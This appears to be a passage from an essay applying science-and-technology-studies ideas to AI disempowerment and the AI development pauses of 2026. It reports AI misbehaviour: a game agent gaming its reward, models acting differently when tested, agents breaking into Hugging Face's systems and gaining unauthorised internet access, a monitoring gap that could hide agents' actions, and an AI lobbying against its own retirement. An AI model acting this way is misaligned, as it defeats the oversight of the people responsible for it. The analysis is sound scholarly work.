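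This reply is a strong argument against the idea that competition quickly selects a single best society. It is weaker against the competition premise, because Japan survived by giving up its old way of life, as the premise predicts. Firms also fail much more often than states, and AI might make both fail sooner.

Competition can also reduce the number of rivals until the survivors can bargain. Morillo notes that by the 1570s the leading Japanese lords were too powerful for any one to conquer the rest. The unification that ended their wars was therefore partly a federation. Milner and Solstad likewise suggest that a few dominant powers can collude to restrict a technology, and they cite American and Soviet cooperation to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think such collusion matters most for the most advanced technologies, where their own theory may apply less well. These technologies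 include the machines that make computer chips, which advanced AI depends on.

The nuclear precedent is limited evidence that rivals will restrain themselves, because the two superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons from others while building thousands for themselves. A similar bargain over AI could protect the leaders' advantage without slowing their own use of AI. The Japanese lords accepted limits on themselves, but only under a ruler who held their families hostage. The pauses of 2026 give some evidence of whether AI companies can hold back without that kind of coercion.

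The most important reply is that competition may force a society to adopt a technology without determining the form it takes. Sweden needed railways, but its parliament decided the state would build the main lines. Britain needed a connected electricity supply and chose a public board to provide it. Japan needed modern industry and weapons after 1853, but its new leaders introduced them in the name of an ancient monarchy.

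Gradual disempowerment depends on the form that adoption takes. People could live with widespread AI if they kept the power to direct it, but that arrangement might not be able to compete. The fate of the samurai shows that some arrangements can't. Japan's new leaders, many of them samurai themselves, could choose among several kinds of modern army, but none of these armies had much of a role for a hereditary class of swordsmen.

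Much therefore depends on what it costs to keep people in charge. If human approval of large loans made a bank's lending 1% more expensive, the bank could probably absorb the cost or persuade customers that the extra care was worth it. At 30%, it would need a law to protect it. Researchers could measure these costs now in each industry, and again as AI improves. There would be room for political choice even under fierce competition if the cost stayed small, but firms in industries where it rose every year would be likely to need rules that bind their rivals too.

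## Scallops and AI agents: whether AI is itself an actor

The leaders who took power in Japan in 1868 had little choice about acquiring modern weapons, but they still decided what kind of army to build. Other histories of technology also identify people who made such choices. Noble found Air Force officers and factory managers behind numerical control, and Pinch and Bijker found racing cyclists behind the safety bicycle. The image of technology as an open door likewise assumes that a person walks through it.

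Someone who believes the disempowerment argument can accept all of this and reply that AI is different. A bicycle couldn't take part in the dispute over what bicycles were for, but an AI system may be able to make decisions, persuade people and design other machines. If it does these things in place of officers, managers and engineers, a future historian may find few people behind the machine.

STS scholars can't simply answer that only people act, because some of them have already denied it. In the 1980s Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, of the School of Mines in Paris, began to treat objects and animals as actors alongside people. Their approach, which became known as actor-network theory, explains an event by tracing the connections among everything that affected it, human or not.

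### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) describes an attempt to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost destroyed the scallop stock at Brest, and the catch at St Brieuc was falling too. Three researchers had seen a possible remedy in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew in safety. The growers then spread the young scallops on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later.

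Nobody knew whether the French species would anchor itself in the same way. The researchers presented this as the question everyone needed them to answer. Fishermen needed the answer to protect their future income, other scientists knew almost nothing about the species, and the scallops wouldn't survive without help. Callon calls the researchers' project an "obligatory passage point", because the others supposedly had to go through it to get what they wanted.

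The researchers hung lines of netted bags in the bay and adjusted them as they learned. Larvae anchored best where tidal currents were weakest and within five metres of the sea floor. Scallops grew more slowly on straw or broom, which packed too tightly for water to flow through. The number of anchored larvae never reached Japanese levels, but about a hundred were enough to convince other scientists that the species anchors itself.

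Callon describes all this in political terms. In his account, the researchers negotiate with the larvae, and the few that anchor represent the others in the bay, as a few elected delegates represent the fishermen. Neither group turned out to represent the rest reliably. In later years the collectors stayed empty. Then, one Christmas Eve, fishermen raided the reserve where the first scallops were growing, although their delegates had supported the project. Callon calls both the scallops and the fishermen dissidents.

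Callon was following a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires a sociologist to describe nature and society in the same vocabulary. He doesn't claim that larvae have opinions. Sociologists of science had treated scientists' claims about nature as open to dispute but their own claims about classes and interests as settled. At St Brieuc both kinds of claim were uncertain, since the researchers misjudged the fishermen as well as the larvae. An explanation that mentioned only people would leave out one of the two reasons the project got into trouble.

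### The door-closer

Latour's best-known example, an automatic door-closer, is more ordinary. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) begins his inquiry with a note he saw on the door of a Paris building one freezing February day. It read "the groom is on strike", with a request to keep the door closed. "Groom" is a French name for the device, which had stopped working.

Latour suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. His example is a door closer. Visitors often leave doors open, letting the heat out. The building's managers could train every visitor or hire a porter, but a porter costs money and may wander off. A strong spring is cheaper, but it slams the door in people's faces, so they have to learn to hurry through. A hydraulic closer takes a little energy from each person who pushes the door and uses it to shut the door gently.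 Even this excludes people who aren't strong enough to push the door, such as Latour's small nephews and his grandmother.

Latour uses "delegation" for the transfer of a task to a thing, and "prescription" for the behaviour the thing requires of people. He adds that door-closers had put thousands of porters out of work. So STS already had an example of a machine that took over a human job, did it more reliably and changed how people behaved, although it had no aims of its own.

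He contrasts the door-closer, which does a porter's job but looks nothing like a porter, with a mechanical roasting spit in Beaune, where he was born. A small smiling figure called le Petit Bertrand seems to turn the spit's handle, but a heavy stone hidden in the mechanism does the work. People could also misjudge what an AI system does by how human it seems. A program with no name or voice that determines who gets a loan may affect people's lives more than a chatbot that uses the word "I" and seems to have moods.

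### Who can speak for a scallop?

The British sociologists of science Collins and Yearley (1992) argued in *Epistemological chicken* that Callon and Latour had taken a step backwards. Callon relied on marine biologists for what he knew about the scallop larvae. If the larvae's behaviour helps explain why the project failed, the biologists become the authorities on that part of the explanation, and the sociologist can only repeat what they report. Engineers would likewise be the authorities on the door-closer. STS scholars had worked for years to show that experts' claims about nature and machines need explaining like anyone else's. Treating things as actors seemed to Collins and Yearley to return authority to the experts and bring back the idea that technology determines what people do.

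Callon and Latour (1992) replied in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, which appeared in the same collection, *Science as Practice and Culture*. They argued that their critics had created the problem by assuming that an explanation must come either from nature or from society. On that assumption, any influence the scallops have is influence that people lose. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people draw the line between nature and society, instead of taking it for granted.

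This is a good answer to the charge of determinism, because the larvae alone didn't settle the outcome at St Brieuc. The tides, the starfish, the design of the nets and the fishermen's impatience also mattered. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about evidence, because when the collectors stayed empty, the researchers blamed water temperature, currents and predators, and Callon could only report this as their interpretation.

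The complaint about evidence is stronger for AI. The people who know most about what an AI system did usually work for the company that built it, and outsiders often depend on that company's records and tests. The company also has reasons to exaggerate the system's independence. A product that acts on its own sounds more valuable, and after an accident, the company looks better if it says the AI decided to act than if it admits it didn't check the system. A historian who accepts such statements would be in the position Collins and Yearley warned against.

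### Two senses of "actor"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "actor" in two senses. In the weak sense, an actor is anything that affects what happens. This is what Latour means when he calls actors "entities that do things", and larvae, tides and door-closers all qualify. In the strong sense, an actor pursues a goal and changes its methods when they fail. The fishermen were actors in this sense, but the door-closer wasn't, because it had only one way to shut a door and couldn't switch to another if somebody wedged the door open.

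The more kinds of obstacle something can get round, the better the strong sense fits it. A thermostat adjusts the heating to reach a set temperature but can't do anything about an open window, whereas a caretaker can close the window, repair the boiler or ask for a bigger budget. Neither sense requires consciousness.

Actor-network theory needs only the weak sense. Callon writes that it doesn't matter what mechanism lies behind the scallops' impulse to survive. The disempowerment argument instead needs AI to fill the roles that give people influence. Kulveit and colleagues write that the danger exists even "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. The porters lost their jobs to a device that had no aims. Similarly, a tax office that can replace its clerks with software no longer depends on them, whether the software has aims or only applies rules.

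So AI could undermine people's influence while remaining an actor mainly in the weak sense, at least in routine work. But a manager or general has to pursue a goal through circumstances that nobody planned for, so AI would have to be an actor in the strong sense, to some degree, before it could run a company or command an army. A system that pursues a goal in this way might also work against people who try to switch it off, which would make disempowerment harder to reverse.

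The authors make their boldest claim about culture, where they say AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role. The printing press and the camera changed how ideas spread, but people still had to write the books and want to read them. AI systems can already write, recommend and summarise stories. The authors expect AI systems to communicate more with one another, and artists to cater increasingly to AI audiences, much as they now do to video recommendation algorithms.

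Their example of an early step is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney was an actor in the weak sense, which doesn't require that it wanted to be copied, and it did little harm.

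The example shows that AI can help preserve a piece of culture that its makers didn't want. It is poor evidence that people are becoming unnecessary to culture, because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating enough to share. The claim about every cultural role is still about what AI could do.

### Creatures, machines and a burning boat

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a more dramatic case in an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares people to a child who sees a frightening shape in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argues, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

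He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He is frightened because developers can't fully explain or predict what these systems do. He points to tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. This matters because developers test a sample of a model's behaviour and treat it as representative of what the model will do in use. If a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently, the sample may mislead them, as the first hundred larvae misled the scallop researchers.

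Clark's other example is a program that he and Dario Amodei described in 2016, when both were at OpenAI. It had learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to score points. It never finished the race, but circled to hit the same targets repeatedly for points, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thinks a language model trained to be helpful presents the same difficulty, because its developers can reward only an approximation of what they want.

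The boat undermines his contrast between creatures and machines, which confuses whether people can predict a system with whether it pursues goals. The currents in St Brieuc Bay were hard to predict but had no goals. The boat pursued a goal by a method its developers hadn't intended, so it was an actor in the strong sense within the tiny world of the game. Yet it was a simple program and easy to predict once somebody had watched it. People had also chosen the points it was trying to collect.

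More recent evidence concerns AI systems that help build other AI systems. In 2025 Clark wrote that AI wasn't yet improving itself but was improving parts of its successors with growing independence. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had reached 26% in August, up from below 1% in February.

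That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share in the important choices. If Claude ran a quarter of the projects while people chose every project and decided what to do with the results, the company would have delegated a lot of labour but little control over its direction. A more revealing measure would be how often researchers overruled Claude, and whether they did so less often after six months.

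In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This behaviour is hard to describe without calling the agents "actors" in the strong sense. But people had designed the test and supplied the computers, and OpenAI could still pause some of its training afterwards. AI systems can therefore already pursue goals in ways that surprise their developers, but they depend on those developers for nearly everything they need.

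### Authority on loan

An AI system can order supplies for a factory only because the factory has given it access to an account and the supplier trusts the factory to pay. If the order is a mistake, the supplier still bills the factory. People give AI this standing through delegation, contracts and law, and in principle they can take it back.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's law also denies it to inanimate objects, features of the environment and nonhuman animals, which include scallops. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Such laws make that harder, because a system that isn't a legal person can't own property or sign a contract in its own name.

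But an AI system doesn't need to be a legal person if it can work through one, such as a company. If the company's directors approve whatever the system recommends, it controls the company's money without owning any of it. The law would treat the directors as in charge, but they might have no more control than le Petit Bertrand, whose hand moves because the mechanism moves it.

Directors could avoid this by checking the system's work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee closely. Checking a random sample would let people control the system's general standard of work, but would give them little control over any particular decision. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, and one reviewer checks a random 100. The reviewer will find two errors a day on average and none on about 13% of days, so the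 reviewer will soon learn that the system makes mistakes. But if just one of the 10,000 decisions is disastrous, the reviewer has only a 1% chance of checking it.

Taking authority back may be harder than granting it. Latour describes being so irritated by a car alarm that sounded until he fastened his seat belt that he had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. The change was simple, and it gave no other driver an advantage over him. A company could legally revoke its AI system's authority to set prices just as easily, but rivals might take its customers while its staff worked out prices by hand. Competition would be enough to keep the AI system in place, without any resistance from the system itself.

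Laws against AI personhood don't remove that pressure, because they limit what an AI system may own but not how much people rely on it. A rule requiring every company in an industry to keep staff who could take over from AI would do more to ensure that people can take back the authority they have lent it.

AI could also affect whether people want the authority back, because unlike a scallop, it could argue for its own protection. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o did so for their own reasons, but a persuasive system whose goal depended on staying in use might encourage such a campaign. In that case, strong agency would make a practical difference, because the system would be influencing the people who were supposed to decide its future.

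### When a relevant group is not human

If companies let AI systems choose which software to buy, software makers would design products to suit those systems, as bicycle makers once built for sportsmen. A historian could still use SCOT to describe the rival designs, the dispute and its closure. The finding that a technology could have developed differently would also still hold. If anything, the scallop case suggests that nonhuman participants make the outcome less predictable.

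But the historian could no longer assume that when society shapes a technology, people have had a say in it. Thousands of copies of one AI model might judge a product more uniformly than any group of people would, and influence its design more than the people who eventually use it.

For now, the historian could trace those judgements back to people, because a company's staff decide how to train the model. So AI's share of AI research matters here, apart from any effect on the speed of progress. If each model largely designed the training of the next, people's original choices would explain less and less of how the latest model behaved.

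Some other findings depend very little on who the actors are. Debts, long contracts and lost skills would limit an AI manager as they limit a human one, so technological momentum would remain. Performativity would also remain, because it doesn't require anyone to believe in the model. The cases of successful refusal, such as the screenwriters' contract, are much more vulnerable to a change of actors, because they depended on companies needing the people who refused.

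Noble's finding that powerful people choose designs that suit them still applies to AI companies, whose directors and engineers decide what their systems may do. To judge how long it will apply, a historian would have to ask who could change an AI system's goals or revoke its authority, and what they would lose by doing so. If an executive could do either and bear the loss, a person is in control in the ordinary sense, however independently the system seems to behave.

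## The AI development pauses of 2026: whether competitors can hold back

In 2026, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their companies' work more than once. If competition leaves companies no real choice, as the competition premise holds, these pauses should be short and cover little, and the companies should lose ground as rivals use the time to overtake them. If people can build restraint, as the premise's critics argue, a pause at one company should lead to pauses at others, and voluntary steps should turn into rules.

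### A pledge dropped

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge and, in effect, adopted the competition premise as policy. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

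Yet in the same month Anthropic began holding back a new model, Mythos, and continued until June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The two decisions are consistent, because the new policy doesn't require a company to wait if it isn't ahead, and a company that is months ahead can wait without falling behind.

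### The summer and autumn pauses

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the world to have the means to slow AI development, a more modest request than an immediate halt. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi notes that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety and compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. Many people who signed would therefore still accept very fast progress.

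Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which all the companies might gain from slowing down together but each has a reason to race. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause training. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again.

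OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The table also includes a delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
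| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Lifted 28 August | Not stated |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training tasks | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks |

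OpenAI spent the September pause testing its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Outsiders couldn't fully confirm that the defences were now adequate. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

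OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But by late November OpenAI had released version 6.2 of Astra, which Zvi mentions in *AI #196*, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned for an improved model.

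### Amodei's appeal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of 2023. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misdirected agents might do. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

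He proposed that companies give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement including authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this let outsiders watch Anthropic but didn't slow it down, and that actually slowing down always depended on somebody else.

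Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs rival xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, as Financial Express reported in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

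### Why a company might slow down but not stop

In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader explains why someone who wants everyone to slow down might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads the field, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good would hand the lead to the rival and lower the chance to 60%.

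Unlike stopping, a short delay could improve the overall chance of a good outcome even if Anthropic delays alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is 70% when Anthropic is as likely as its rival to lead. A delay makes Anthropic's AI safer, raising the chance of a good outcome if it leads from 80% to 85%, but reduces its chance of leading to 45%. The overall chance rises slightly, to about 71%. If the rival also delays and its AI becomes safer by the same amount, Anthropic keeps its even chance of leading and the overall chance rises to 75%. On these numbers, Anthropic should delay a little on its own, never stop on its own, and try hard to persuade the rival to join in.

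That is roughly how Anthropic has behaved. But the reasoning depends on its belief that it is safer than its rivals. People at every company have reasons to believe this about their own company, and if they all believe it, no company will stop first.

### Agreements and law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. Infobae notes that Amodei's second step would require the US government to grant an exemption. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News.

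This complicates the idea that competition is outside anyone's control. American law deliberately keeps rivals competing, usually for good reasons, and Congress could make an exception. In 2023, screenwriters could bargain with an alliance of all the major studios, but AI companies have no equivalent arrangement for limiting the pace of development.

Even agreements that wouldn't slow any company down have been hard to reach. Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to stress-test each other's models, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The talks collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, thinks the failure reveals a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed deal is weak evidence for such a broad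 claim, especially since the companies had more reason to cooperate by September. That month an OpenAI executive said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

The US government encouraged AI companies to police themselves but did not compel them to. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI. A few days earlier, Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

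On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limiting the pace of the most advanced AI. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment.

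Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. They would track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, so it isn't yet a good basis for a shared limit. According to UA.News, OpenAI also did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

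The companies moved from general appeals to specific proposals in less than three months, but Congress hadn't enacted them by the end of November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the states have led AI regulation so far and expects the coming shift of power in Washington to matter.

The commitment on evaluators spread furthest. Anthropic made it, OpenAI matched it, and the White House accord recommended something similar. But Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company that shows outsiders how it trains its models risks helping its competitors, so competition limits even how much outside scrutiny a company will allow.

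### How much time did the pauses buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures. In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research continues during the delay, which Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

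The 14-day wait would do more, because it would apply to each new model that advances the frontier. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

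These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown because it thinks making superhuman AI safe would take many years. A slowdown of that length would almost certainly require an agreement with China, because Anthropic and other American companies are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones and would lose their lead long before the slowdown ended. Amodei puts less weight on international agreement and thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, companies might be able to slow down enough within the leads they already have.

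The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues for acting at home first. If American companies slow down, it argues, Chinese companies will slow down too because they will have less capable American models to draw on. The simplest version of the competition premise overlooks this effect because it treats a rival's progress as independent of the company that pauses. The effect lasts only while the leader stays ahead, since a rival that has caught up no longer needs the leader's models.

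### Revenue, rank and rivals

Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day halt, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Such models take months to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that either company took advantage of the halt. Google's later releases are better evidence of whether rivals held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which ridicules Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

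The companies that paused don't seem to have fallen behind. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave their best models the same score and called the frontier a two-horse race. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, up from the more than $65 billion Reuters had reported for the end of July. He put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, close to what Axios reported in late September. That could mean OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, or only that nobody had published a newer figure.

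So far, the prediction that pauses would be short and partial has held up, but the prediction that they would hurt the companies that paused hasn't. That is partly because the pauses were short. Eleven days is too little time for customers to leave or for a rival to build anything new. The delay to pretraining hasn't had time to affect sales either, because the delayed model doesn't exist yet. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October, Anthropic mentioned the delay and warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches.

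Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, UA.News reported. But a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

A slowdown might help the companies financially. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that each new model costs much more than the last, and that investors would more easily see how the companies could make a profit if they spent less on the race. If so, a pause would be weaker evidence that companies can resist competition, because saving money would be part of the reason for it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed that the industry should slow down, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if it did.

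### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from the companies that made them. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, but it accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

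According to UA.News, Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If embedded evaluators confirmed this, it would be more convincing than a date, because a company that has given its researchers other work can't quickly make up the lost time.

The causes of the pauses matter as much as their length. OpenAI stopped after its systems had failed, when carrying on would have been embarrassing and perhaps dangerous, so its pause doesn't show that it can resist competitive pressure. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a better test, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. It is also the longest of the training pauses, and the only one a company has offered to extend if its safeguards aren't ready.

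That makes one clear case of a company holding back, and at the beginning of December its pause still had about a month left. The case weighs against the strongest form of the competition premise, that a company in a close race can't hold back at all, but it doesn't show that a company could hold back for longer than its lead.

### Building AI and using it

The companies paused AI development, but disempowerment depends on AI's use, and there is little sign that use slowed. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, but only because heavy use of Astra was straining its computers, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anthropic's growing revenue suggests that its customers were using AI more, though revenue doesn't show whether they were asking for advice or handing over decisions. Anthropic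 did put the general release of its newest models on hold until it could detect misuse better, but customers could keep using those already on sale.

Two measures did restrict use, both inside the companies. During its September halt, OpenAI stopped its own staff from running its most capable models with tools. Anthropic's 14-day rule is closer to what would matter for disempowerment, because it keeps a new model out of a particular kind of work while people study it. The pressure to delegate is probably strongest for that work, since a company that uses its best model to improve the next one gains time on its rivals. But Anthropic exempts safety research, so a new model may start at once on the work that people rely on to keep AI under control.

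The few leading developers hadn't reached a binding agreement after five months of public support for slowing down. The organisations that use AI would find it even harder to reach one, because there are far more of them. But many of these organisations face weaker competition than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and could limit their use of AI without anyone else's consent.
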